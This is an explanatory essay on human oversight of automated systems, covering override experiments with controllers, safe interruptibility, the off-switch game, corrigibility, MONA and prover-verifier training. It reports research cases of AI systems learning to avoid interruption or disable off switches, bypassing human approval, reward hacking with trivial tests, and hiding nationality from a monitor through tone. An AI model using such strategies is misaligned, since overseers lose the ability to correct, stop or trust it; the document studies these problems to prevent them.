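Before overruling a machine, people often ask whether they would have done the same. An experiment with air traffic controllers suggests this test is unreliable. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment, which Westin first published with Hilburn and Borst in 2014. Sixteen controllers in Ireland resolved conflicts between simulated aircraft by hand. About three weeks later, they saw the same conflicts with the map rotated and the place names changed. This time, they could accept or reject a suggested solution, which they believed came from an automated system.

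There was no such system. Half of the suggestions were the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently but safely. The controllers accepted 75.0 percent of their own solutions and 56.6 percent of their colleagues'. They therefore rejected about a quarter of their own solutions without recognising them. (The project's web page, TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, gives a slightly lower figure, 61 of 256.)

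The experiment had no comparison with human advice, so it cannot show whether the controllers were prejudiced against machines. In a small follow-up, Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, told five experienced controllers that some suggestions came from a colleague and others from automation. The controllers rejected only one suggestion in 20, so the test could not show much about prejudice either way. Two participants said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with.

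Inconsistency is a more likely explanation. When 14 controllers solved the same conflict four times, most were consistent in broad terms, such as which aircraft passed behind the other, but much less consistent in the details. Only three, for example, turned the same aircraft to the right every time. Controllers may therefore reject their own solution from last month because they would now solve the conflict differently.

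If these controllers are typical, experts will reject many good strategies even when a machine solves problems exactly as they do. The 18-percentage-point gap between how often they rejected their own solutions and their colleagues' is a better measure of how much unfamiliarity adds, but an emergent strategy may be far less familiar than a colleague's solution.

The controllers also accepted more suggestions in heavy traffic (74.6 percent) than in light traffic (57.0 percent). Westin suspects that the controllers had less time to evaluate the suggestions, so a rise in acceptance under pressure doesn't necessarily mean that operators find the machine more convincing.

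### People and machines together

Experiments on many other tasks give a similar picture. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 studies. They measured each difference in performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation.

On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Here g is the difference in performance divided by the standard deviation, which lets researchers compare tasks that are scored differently. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

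That study covered mostly older kinds of AI. The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but again worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). They did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The comparison with the better of the two rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the result agrees with the earlier one, which people compiled by hand.

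In many of these experiments, people worked jointly with machines instead of just approving or rejecting their advice, so the results are indirect evidence about overrides. They are still evidence against the common assumption that adding a person to a good system can only help.

### Why an overseer may never learn which is better

An organisation could avoid these losses by leaving each task to the person or the machine, whichever is better at it, but the person in charge may never find out which that is. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan model someone who supervises a machine through a series of important decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The overseer starts with a belief about whether the machine is better and updates it with each result. But she wants to make the best choice for each patient, so she won't experiment just to learn about the machine.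 She also sees whether the machine was right only when she acts, because without a biopsy she has no result to compare with its advice.

A simplified example shows how learning can stop. Suppose a doctor and a machine disagree only when the machine recommends a biopsy that the doctor would skip. In these cases, a good machine is right 80 percent of the time and a bad one 20 percent. The doctor initially thinks the machine is equally likely to be good or bad, and follows it unless it seems more likely to be bad. Each biopsy multiplies the doctor's odds that the machine is good by 4 (0.8/0.2) if the machine was right, and by ¼ (0.2/0.8) if it was wrong.

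If the machine is wrong the first time, the odds fall from 1 to ¼. The doctor then skips every biopsy on which they disagree, gets no new evidence and never changes her mind. Let q be the chance that a good machine eventually loses her trust in this way. It can be wrong at once, with probability 0.2. Otherwise the odds rise to 4, and later errors have to bring them down two steps, which has probability q². This gives

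q = 0.2 + 0.8q²,

and the relevant solution is q = 0.25. The doctor would permanently reject one good machine in four, even though she reasons correctly from everything she sees.

In de Véricourt and Gurkan's fuller model, the overseer may also never make up her mind, regularly overruling the machine without rejecting it completely. Or she may become convinced that the machine is better when it isn't. *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, an article from the researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin, concludes that people who keep overriding an algorithm are not necessarily averse to algorithms. Their work may not give them the evidence they need to judge it.

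Bail judges have the same problem, since they never see what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues could get around it only because they had data from many judges who made different decisions about similar defendants. An organisation can also get around it by pooling its overseers' results, or by following the machine in a random sample of disagreements where a mistake would do little harm.

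### Do explanations help?

Explanations don't reliably make people better at overriding, though they might let an overseer who can't learn from results judge a recommendation by its reasons. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) tested this at a large fashion company, where staff decided how many of each product to send to each shop. Staff received recommendations from either a model they could interpret or an opaque one that performed about equally well. When demand seemed highly uncertain, they accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often and made better decisions with it. Interviews suggested that staff who could follow a model's reasoning were too confident that they could correct it. Staff trusted the opaque model partly because respected colleagues had helped to develop it.

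Westin and colleagues found that trainee controllers accepted suggestions equally often with or without a clearer display. The nine trainees used two displays, one of which showed more fully how nearby aircraft limited their options, and they said this one made the reasons for a solution much easier to understand. The sample was small, and the clearer display gave more information about the traffic than about the advice.

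The newest evidence is more favourable to explanations. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger improvements over people working alone when the AI explained its answers. They warn that this result is exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ in other ways too. It also doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors. If an AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to follow it more often will improve their results, even if it also makes the AI's mistakes more convincing.

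The staff in Allegheny County saw only a score, with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of the inputs might have exposed the glitch, but it might also have discouraged staff from checking the original records. Independent information may be more useful to an overseer than an explanation of the machine's reasoning.

### What the law requires

European law relies heavily on human overseers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk,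 such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The US Defense Department takes a looser approach to autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Commanders can also exercise judgment beforehand, by deciding where, when and against which targets to use a weapon. Deciding beforehand makes sense when an operator would have only seconds to review each decision, but it makes it more important to test the weapon in realistic conditions, which the directive also requires.

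Both rules give people the power to intervene, but neither ensures that they will use it well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies and concludes that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect. Green also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe enough to use. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to approve the proposal.

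The bail study strongly supports Green's first point. The child-welfare study is the best reply to it, because staff there caught many errors. Defenders of oversight can also argue that it has purposes besides accuracy. A defendant may be entitled to have a person consider the case and answer for the decision. This is a good reason to keep a judge, but it doesn't show that the judge will correct the algorithm's mistakes.

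Making overseers more accountable may not help much either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their previous behavior. Recommendations can also affect decisions without changing anyone's view of the facts. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations changed the consequences judges expected from certain decisions. A judge who follows an algorithm may, for instance, expect less blame if the defendant commits another crime.

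A more selective policy would let only the best overseers overrule the machine, but they are hard to identify. The judges in the bail study averaged about 600 cases each, and Angelova and colleagues still considered their estimates too imprecise to rate individual judges reliably. Organisations may find it easier to identify the kinds of case in which overrides help, because they can combine the records of all their staff. The car-parts retailer, for example, could let merchants overrule the program on new products but not on established ones.

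## What does a learning system learn from being overridden?

People who override a machine may also be training it. A system that is still learning adjusts to being blocked, as it does to everything else that happens, while a finished policy stays the same however often an operator blocks it. The learning system may learn to avoid situations in which people intervene, or come to rely on a device that corrects its mistakes. If it plans ahead, it could work out how an override would affect its goal before anyone has used one.

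### A robot that learns to stay indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a reward of 1, compared with 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing.

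Ignoring the time it takes to go outside, a trip earns 1 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, or 0.5 on average. Sorting earns 0.6. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although it would have gone outside if nobody had interrupted it. The shutdowns make going outside less rewarding, so the robot learns to avoid it even without an instinct for self-preservation. Disabling the off switch would also increase its reward, if it found a way to do so.

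Whether this is a fault depends on why people stop the robot. If they stop it because rain damages it, they should want it to stay in on wet days, and a better reward would include the damage. Orseau and Armstrong assume instead that the reward is already correct and that interruptions are not part of the task. Under that assumption, the robot should act as if nobody will interrupt it again.

Engineers might try to do this by deleting the interrupted trips from the training data, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that doing so is also likely to introduce a bias. If people usually stop the robot when it is about to fall off a ramp, for example, deleting those trips leaves only the successful ones and makes the ramp look safer than it is.

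### Why the learning rule matters

To prevent the bias, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy, during which the robot follows a different rule, such as "stop moving". Whether this works depends on how the robot learns.

Q-learning, the method Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs used, moves its estimate of an action's value towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

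where r is the reward and s′ the new situation. A similar method called Sarsa moves the estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, a_next),

where a_next is the action the system actually takes next. If an operator forces a bad next action, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the action that came before. Q-learning doesn't, because it uses the best next action whether or not the operator allows it. It records the bad result only against the forced action, which is accurate.

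A small example from the same paper shows the difference. In one room, a robot can earn 0.9 by staying or 1 by moving to a second room. There it can earn 1 again, but at least half the time the operator interrupts and forces an action that earns nothing. The discount factor γ is 0.5.

Staying in the first room forever is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8. Always taking the action that earns 1 would be worth 2 without interruptions, but interruptions reduce that to at most 1.75 (1 for the first step, 0.25 for the second and 0.5 for all later steps). Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first room, where nobody interrupts. Q-learning still values moving at 2 and staying for one more step at 1.9 (0.9 + 0.5 × 2), so it learns to move. Engineers can correct Sarsa by having it update with an action drawn from the robot's own policy whenever an operator forces a different one.

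Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if any bias from interruptions disappears in the long run. Their proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation. If people always stopped it outdoors, it would never learn the value of carrying a box there, so the stop button must sometimes fail. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, a press takes effect with probability 1 − c/√n after n visits to a situation, where c is at most 1. If c is 1, one press in 100 still fails after 10,000 visits. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows learning in the situations where people use it. An occasional failure might be tolerable when a robot is getting wet, but not when it is about to hit someone, so engineers would have to do this part of the training in simulation.

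Ignoring interruptions also has drawbacks. A safely interruptible robot will keep setting out in the rain, and someone will have to fetch it each time. To end a strategy for good, an operator still has to change the reward. Orseau and Armstrong also point out that a robot should prepare for a scheduled shutdown, for example at 2 a.m. every night. A robot that expects no more interruptions might still be carrying a box when it shuts down.

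Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an idealised agent, which could learn to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense. Some people argue that a sufficiently intelligent system would inevitably resist shutdown, and this agent is a counterexample, although no computer could run it. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of choosing actions from a table of estimated values.

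### Training with a safety device

Run-time assurance can override a system far more often than a person would. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents in simulation to see how this affects learning. In one task, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from another and had to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. A safety device enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres.

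The researchers trained ten agents in each way and tested them with and without the device. The table gives the results for a two-dimensional version of the task and a Simplex device that simulated its backup before accepting a command.

| How the agents trained | Docked with the device | Docked without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| No device, no penalty | 73% | 27% |
| No device, penalty for breaking the speed limit | 91% | 93% |
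| Device, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Device, penalty for each intervention | 73% | 46% |
| Device, its commands recorded as the agent's own | 2% | 0% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the device, but the drop from 92 to 34 percent doesn't show that training with it made them worse. Agents trained without the device also did much better with it, and without it they did slightly worse than those trained with it. More likely, neither group had learned to respect the speed limit, because nothing in their reward encouraged it. Agents that lost reward for speeding did well with or without the device.

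Penalising an agent for each intervention worked better in other setups. In a three-dimensional version of the task with the same type of device, agents trained this way docked in 89 percent of runs with the device and 92 percent without it. Agents trained the same way from different random starting points could still differ in whether they became dependent on the device.

Agents can depend on a device that overrides them even if they dock almost as often without it. Another device checked a fixed formula instead of simulating the backup. Agents trained with it, but without a penalty for interventions, docked in 85 percent of runs with the device and 83 percent without it. But without the device, they broke a speed limit in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run, while agents penalised for interventions did so in about one step per run.

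Agents trained with the device's commands recorded as their own hardly ever docked. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that constant corrections near the limit stopped the agents from exploring alternatives. The result fits Orseau and Armstrong's warning about altering the training data.

The agents in the table used PPO, which, like Sarsa, learns from the policy it is following. The researchers found less dependence with SAC, which, like Q-learning, can learn from actions that its current policy didn't choose. This is weak evidence for a difference between the methods, because the SAC agents rarely docked and the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind.

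Relying on a safety device can also have advantages. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that chose a command and how long to wait before sending the next one. Longer waits are useful because they reduce communication. Without the safety device and the penalty for triggering it, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart. The experiment removed both together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

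Depending on a safety device is acceptable if the device always works. But Auto GCAS, for example, doesn't start a recovery when equipment it needs has failed, so a controller that had learned to rely on it could crash the aircraft. Engineers who train a system with a safety device should also test it in a simulator without the device, and count unsafe actions as well as completed tasks.

### The off-switch game

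A system that can predict the effects of a shutdown may have a reason to prevent one even if it has never experienced one. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". For almost any goal, a robot will usually achieve less if someone switches it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell et al., 2016) examines when a robot would leave its off switch alone. A robot considering an action can take it at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but only she knows how much the action is worth to her.

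Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. A human who never makes mistakes would approve the action only when it is good, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The robot does better by waiting, even though it estimates that the action is probably good, because the human's decision shows whether it is.

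If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e.

This is more than 2 when e is below about 0.43. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalizes this calculation to any beliefs the robot may have and to a human who may misjudge good and bad actions at different rates.

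The threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident. In the table, a good action is still worth +10 and a bad one −30.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 6 | 9 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 8 | 9.5 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |

A robot that is 99 percent sure should wait for a human only if she is wrong less than 3 percent of the time. The air traffic controllers in the previous section rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. Even a perfect human would add only 0.3, so asking her would not be worthwhile if her time and trouble outweighed that gain.

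The game therefore offers the least protection in the cases where people most disagree about overriding. A system with a strange but successful strategy will tend to be confident, and its overseers will tend to reject good actions they don't understand. Bypassing them may be right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. But the system's confidence can also be misplaced. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until just before it lost its stones.

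The robot also has to be uncertain about what people want, and most learning systems aren't built that way. The racing boat's program, for example, treated the game's score as the goal. A robot that is certain of its goal has no reason to wait for a human who might make a mistake. A robot also gains nothing by waiting if it regards shutdowns as random, because it then learns nothing about the action from them.

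Designers could make a robot more likely to wait for a human's decision by exaggerating its uncertainty, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If it had another source, it might disable the off switch, get the information it needed and then act without the human's decision.

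### Obedience and mistaken models

A robot can also learn what a person wants from the orders she gives. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses past orders to estimate a person's preferences and then chooses the action that suits them best. If the person sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own preferences, the best robot of the second kind does better on average, but only by sometimes disobeying her. As it learns more, it follows fewer of her mistaken orders, until it follows only those that serve her preferences.

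This assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. Suppose a delivery robot considers only time and energy, and can choose between three routes that take 10, 20 and 30 minutes and use energy in the same proportion. Its owner orders it to take the 20-minute route because the other two pass a school. No preference about time and energy alone can explain this order, since someone who wanted less of both would choose the shortest route and someone who wanted more would choose the longest. The robot will treat the order as a mistake, no matter how often she repeats it.

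In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out important features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first, but still did better than those that always obeyed. The researchers conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

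One proposed way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features is to obey its first orders, ten in the simulations, and check whether the model can explain each order taken separately. A good model should nearly always be able to. If the model often can't, the robot continues to obey. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

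An operator can apply the same idea to an emergent strategy. If a system's model often fails to account for people's overrides, the people may be wrong, but the model may also be missing something they care about. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows at least as much as the robot about whether an action is good. In practice, a machine may have more sensors or have read files its operator hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a machine may then have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person who shares its goal.

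In their example, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system. The assistant has obtained a program for the job, and only it knows which version the program was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

| | Program for version 1 | Program for version 2 |
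|---|---:|---:|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission but can't say which program it has, the user refuses on version 1, where running the program is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2, where it is worth 2. The average over both versions is 1. The assistant can do better by running the version 1 program without asking and asking only about the other. This policy bypasses the user half the time and averages (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75, the best possible without further communication.

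If the assistant could tell her which program it had, she would approve only the matching one. The average would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant could always ask her. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the side that is told can safely make every decision.

Giving the human more information or allowing limited communication sometimes makes the best policy defer to her less. In the file example, if the user didn't know her version either, she would approve every request. The average would be 0.5, which no other policy could beat, so the assistant would lose nothing by always asking. Once she knows her version, she refuses every request on version 1, even when the program would work, which gives the assistant a reason to bypass her.

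The Trane controller's 47 °F setting raises a similar problem. An engineer who saw only the setting might have vetoed it, but one who also saw that two sensors disagreed could have investigated why. A machine that asks for approval should therefore supply the observations behind its request. But the proofs cover only a single decision and assume that asking has no drawbacks.

### Corrigibility

Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people modify it or switch it off to prevent harm. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats safe interruptibility as one part of corrigibility. A warehouse robot could learn nothing from its shutdowns and still resist engineers trying to change its reward.

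In 2015, Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky tried to adjust an agent's goal so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. One way to create indifference is to compensate the agent for any reward it would lose by being shut down. If the warehouse robot received its usual outdoor reward each time someone carried it in from the rain, it would have no reason to stay indoors. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep its off switch working, whereas an uncertain robot in the off-switch game has one as long as it considers the human's judgement good enough.

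Wängberg and colleagues list two other approaches. Designers could prevent an agent from learning that shutdown is possible, though it would then be unable to prepare for one. Or they could make it prefer shutdown, so that it would switch itself off as soon as it was able to cause damage. That limits both the harm and the useful work it can do.

Researchers have mostly studied these approaches in simple models, and it isn't clear how well they apply to large language models. In some recent tests, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though such tests don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Developers commonly train these models with policy-search methods, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether agents trained with such methods can be safely interrupted.

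## Should machines be trained to use only strategies people can follow?

Developers can act before a system learns an unwanted strategy, by choosing a training method that gives it no reason to learn strategies people can't follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose one such method in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward, which works only if someone can tell that the behaviour is bad. MONA is a method for cases where nobody can. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the strategies people can evaluate to the area under a spotlight. Other researchers try to widen the spotlight by improving people's ability to supervise AI, while MONA leaves it as it is and removes the system's reason to use strategies outside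 it.

### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

Because ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the discounted sum of present and future rewards, it can find actions that pay off only later, whether or not anyone understands them. At step i of a task, MONA replaces all the later rewards with a forecast and maximises

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where rᵢ is the immediate reward and Aᵢ, the approval, is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can do research, consult other people or ask the system to explain itself, but the approval must not depend on what the action later turns out to cause. In practice, developers cut each recorded attempt into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and then train as usual.

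One of the team's experiments shows why an opaque plan gets no reward under this rule. In a small grid world, an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It gains 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole.

Suppose the direct route takes 4 moves and the trick takes 12, with a penalty of 0.01 per move. The direct route earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and the trick earns 2 − 0.12 = 1.88, so ordinary training teaches the trick. Under MONA, if the first move is towards the hole, the overseer expects the agent to deliver one box in three more moves and values that at 0.97. Subtracting the penalty for the first move gives a total of 0.96. If the first move is towards the camera, the overseer sees a detour that leaves, say, five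 moves to go, so the total is 0.94. The second box would be worth far more than this difference, but its value doesn't count towards the first move. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick, as long as it sees no benefit in the first step.

A system trained on the overseer's forecasts can do more than copy people. Suppose an expert driver would normally turn left at a junction and arrive in 30 minutes but, when asked to compare, estimates that turning right and then driving as usual would take 28 minutes. A system trained with MONA would turn right instead of copying the expert, then repeat the comparison at the next junction. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecasts correctly estimate the reward from continuing as the expert would, the trained policy earns at least as much reward as the expert.

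### What happened in the experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in the grid world and in two tasks for a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the language tasks, both methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether training passed the final reward back to the earlier step.

In the first language task, the model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then a program to pass them. An automated grader checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model scored well on its own tests and poorly on a separate set of good ones. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the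 separate ones, so a developer who chose between the two models by their scores on their own tests would have picked the one that wrote worse programs.

The second task was to judge loan applications without considering nationality. The model first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any mention or hint of nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant using only that summary. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best average score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

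After ordinary training, the model exceeded that limit while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it described the same income and expenses as a cause for concern. Scores fell sharply after such swaps, which confirms that the decisions depended on nationality. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and swapping nationalities made no difference.

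In the grid world, training agents to look more steps ahead helped them learn the task but made them more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera required two or three boxes instead of one, agents could safely be trained to look further ahead. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps its most dangerous trick required, so they would have to guess cautiously.

Another experiment was inconclusive because the agents did not learn the collusion that MONA was meant to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding information in the size of their bids, but settled on competitive bidding under both ordinary training and MONA.

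### What the overseer may look at

The advantage disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by giving each summary to a separate, fixed copy of the model and scoring that copy's decision. The model being trained learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how closely they depend on results. The safest is to approve an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally, but this limits the system to plans the overseer could carry out. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful the action would be if the system continued, since people can evaluate many plans they couldn't produce. Asking a prediction market is riskier because traders might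 notice that a summary's tone reveals nationality, correctly predict a high score and so cause the overseer to reward the trick. The riskiest is to wait for the real outcome and base approval on it, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

A reader of the blog post objected that this kind of training might produce actions that impress the overseer but accomplish nothing. A respondent gave the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but would then approve going back and clicking on "Book", so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. The respondent also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, which would prevent many simple mistakes without revealing whether the whole plan had worked.

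Scoring individual steps isn't enough. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that lists MONA among the remedies, notes that rewarding only the final result leaves the steps in between unconstrained. Process-based training addresses this by scoring the steps too. But the model that wrote ten identical tests had received scores for both its tests and its program. Ordinary training still passed the program's reward back to the test-writing step, and easy tests made that reward larger.

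### The good strategies that MONA would lose

MONA also blocks good strategies whose value no overseer would have predicted. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. The system could try to explain an unfamiliar action before the overseer judges it, and a good explanation would get some of these strategies approved. For example, the colder water in Google's data centres surprised an operator, but an engineer could have followed the reasoning. But allowing explanations also rewards the system for being persuasive.

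A system can still cheat within a single step. In the programming task, it could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can detect such tricks more easily than long plans, and that developers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage. Their argument is plausible when each step is a click on a web page, but less so when a capable system's single step might be a long computer program.

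The team advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because of the lost performance. They thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and developers didn't trust their monitor to catch them all. They developed the method mainly for future systems far more capable than people.

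Those systems would need an overseer whose forecasts are good enough to learn from. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined this in the grid world by replacing the exact forecasts with ones from simple programs that had learned from examples. The first two rows of the table come from data that Farquhar's team released, so they confirm the team's published figures but don't independently replicate the experiment.

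| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact forecasts | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned forecasts (Heath's best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

With learned forecasts, the agent never cheated, but it seldom did anything useful. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. He also ran most settings only once and trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. With longer training, the agent might have become competent or learned to cheat.

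### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

MONA restricts how a system plans. Developers can instead leave planning unrestricted and train the system to present its answers in a form that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

Researchers first rewarded a language model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. As the model's training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

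The researchers then trained two models in alternation. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. In half the cases, the researchers told the prover to be helpful and rewarded it for solutions that were correct and convincing; in the other half, they told it to be sneaky and rewarded it for solutions that were wrong but convincing. After each round, they retrained the verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so that it learned to detect the newest kinds of misleading solution.

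The small verifier stood in for a person supervising a more capable system. The method worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but training became unstable when it had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes, though Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

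By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as they could before training, and far more of the solutions were correct. But the prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that developers could avoid some of it by letting a model reason freely and then having it write a separate proof for the reader.

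If an answer came with a separate proof, nobody would have to follow the strategy that found it. This works well in mathematics, where a correct proof settles the matter. It is less useful for a Go move or a cooling plan, because there is seldom a short proof that either is the best choice. The training also relied on problems with known answers, while people most need help with problems they can't solve. It produced a model that could write subtly wrong solutions on request. In a pilot study, people found these solutions harder to catch as training progressed, though the researchers warn that the study had design flaws.

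### Paying to keep reasoning readable

Developers who rely on a model's chain of thought use more computing power to keep the reasoning readable, rather than giving up accuracy. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation a monitorability tax. For example, if the smaller model uses a third as much computation per word but writes five times as many words, it uses about 67 percent more computation than the larger model.

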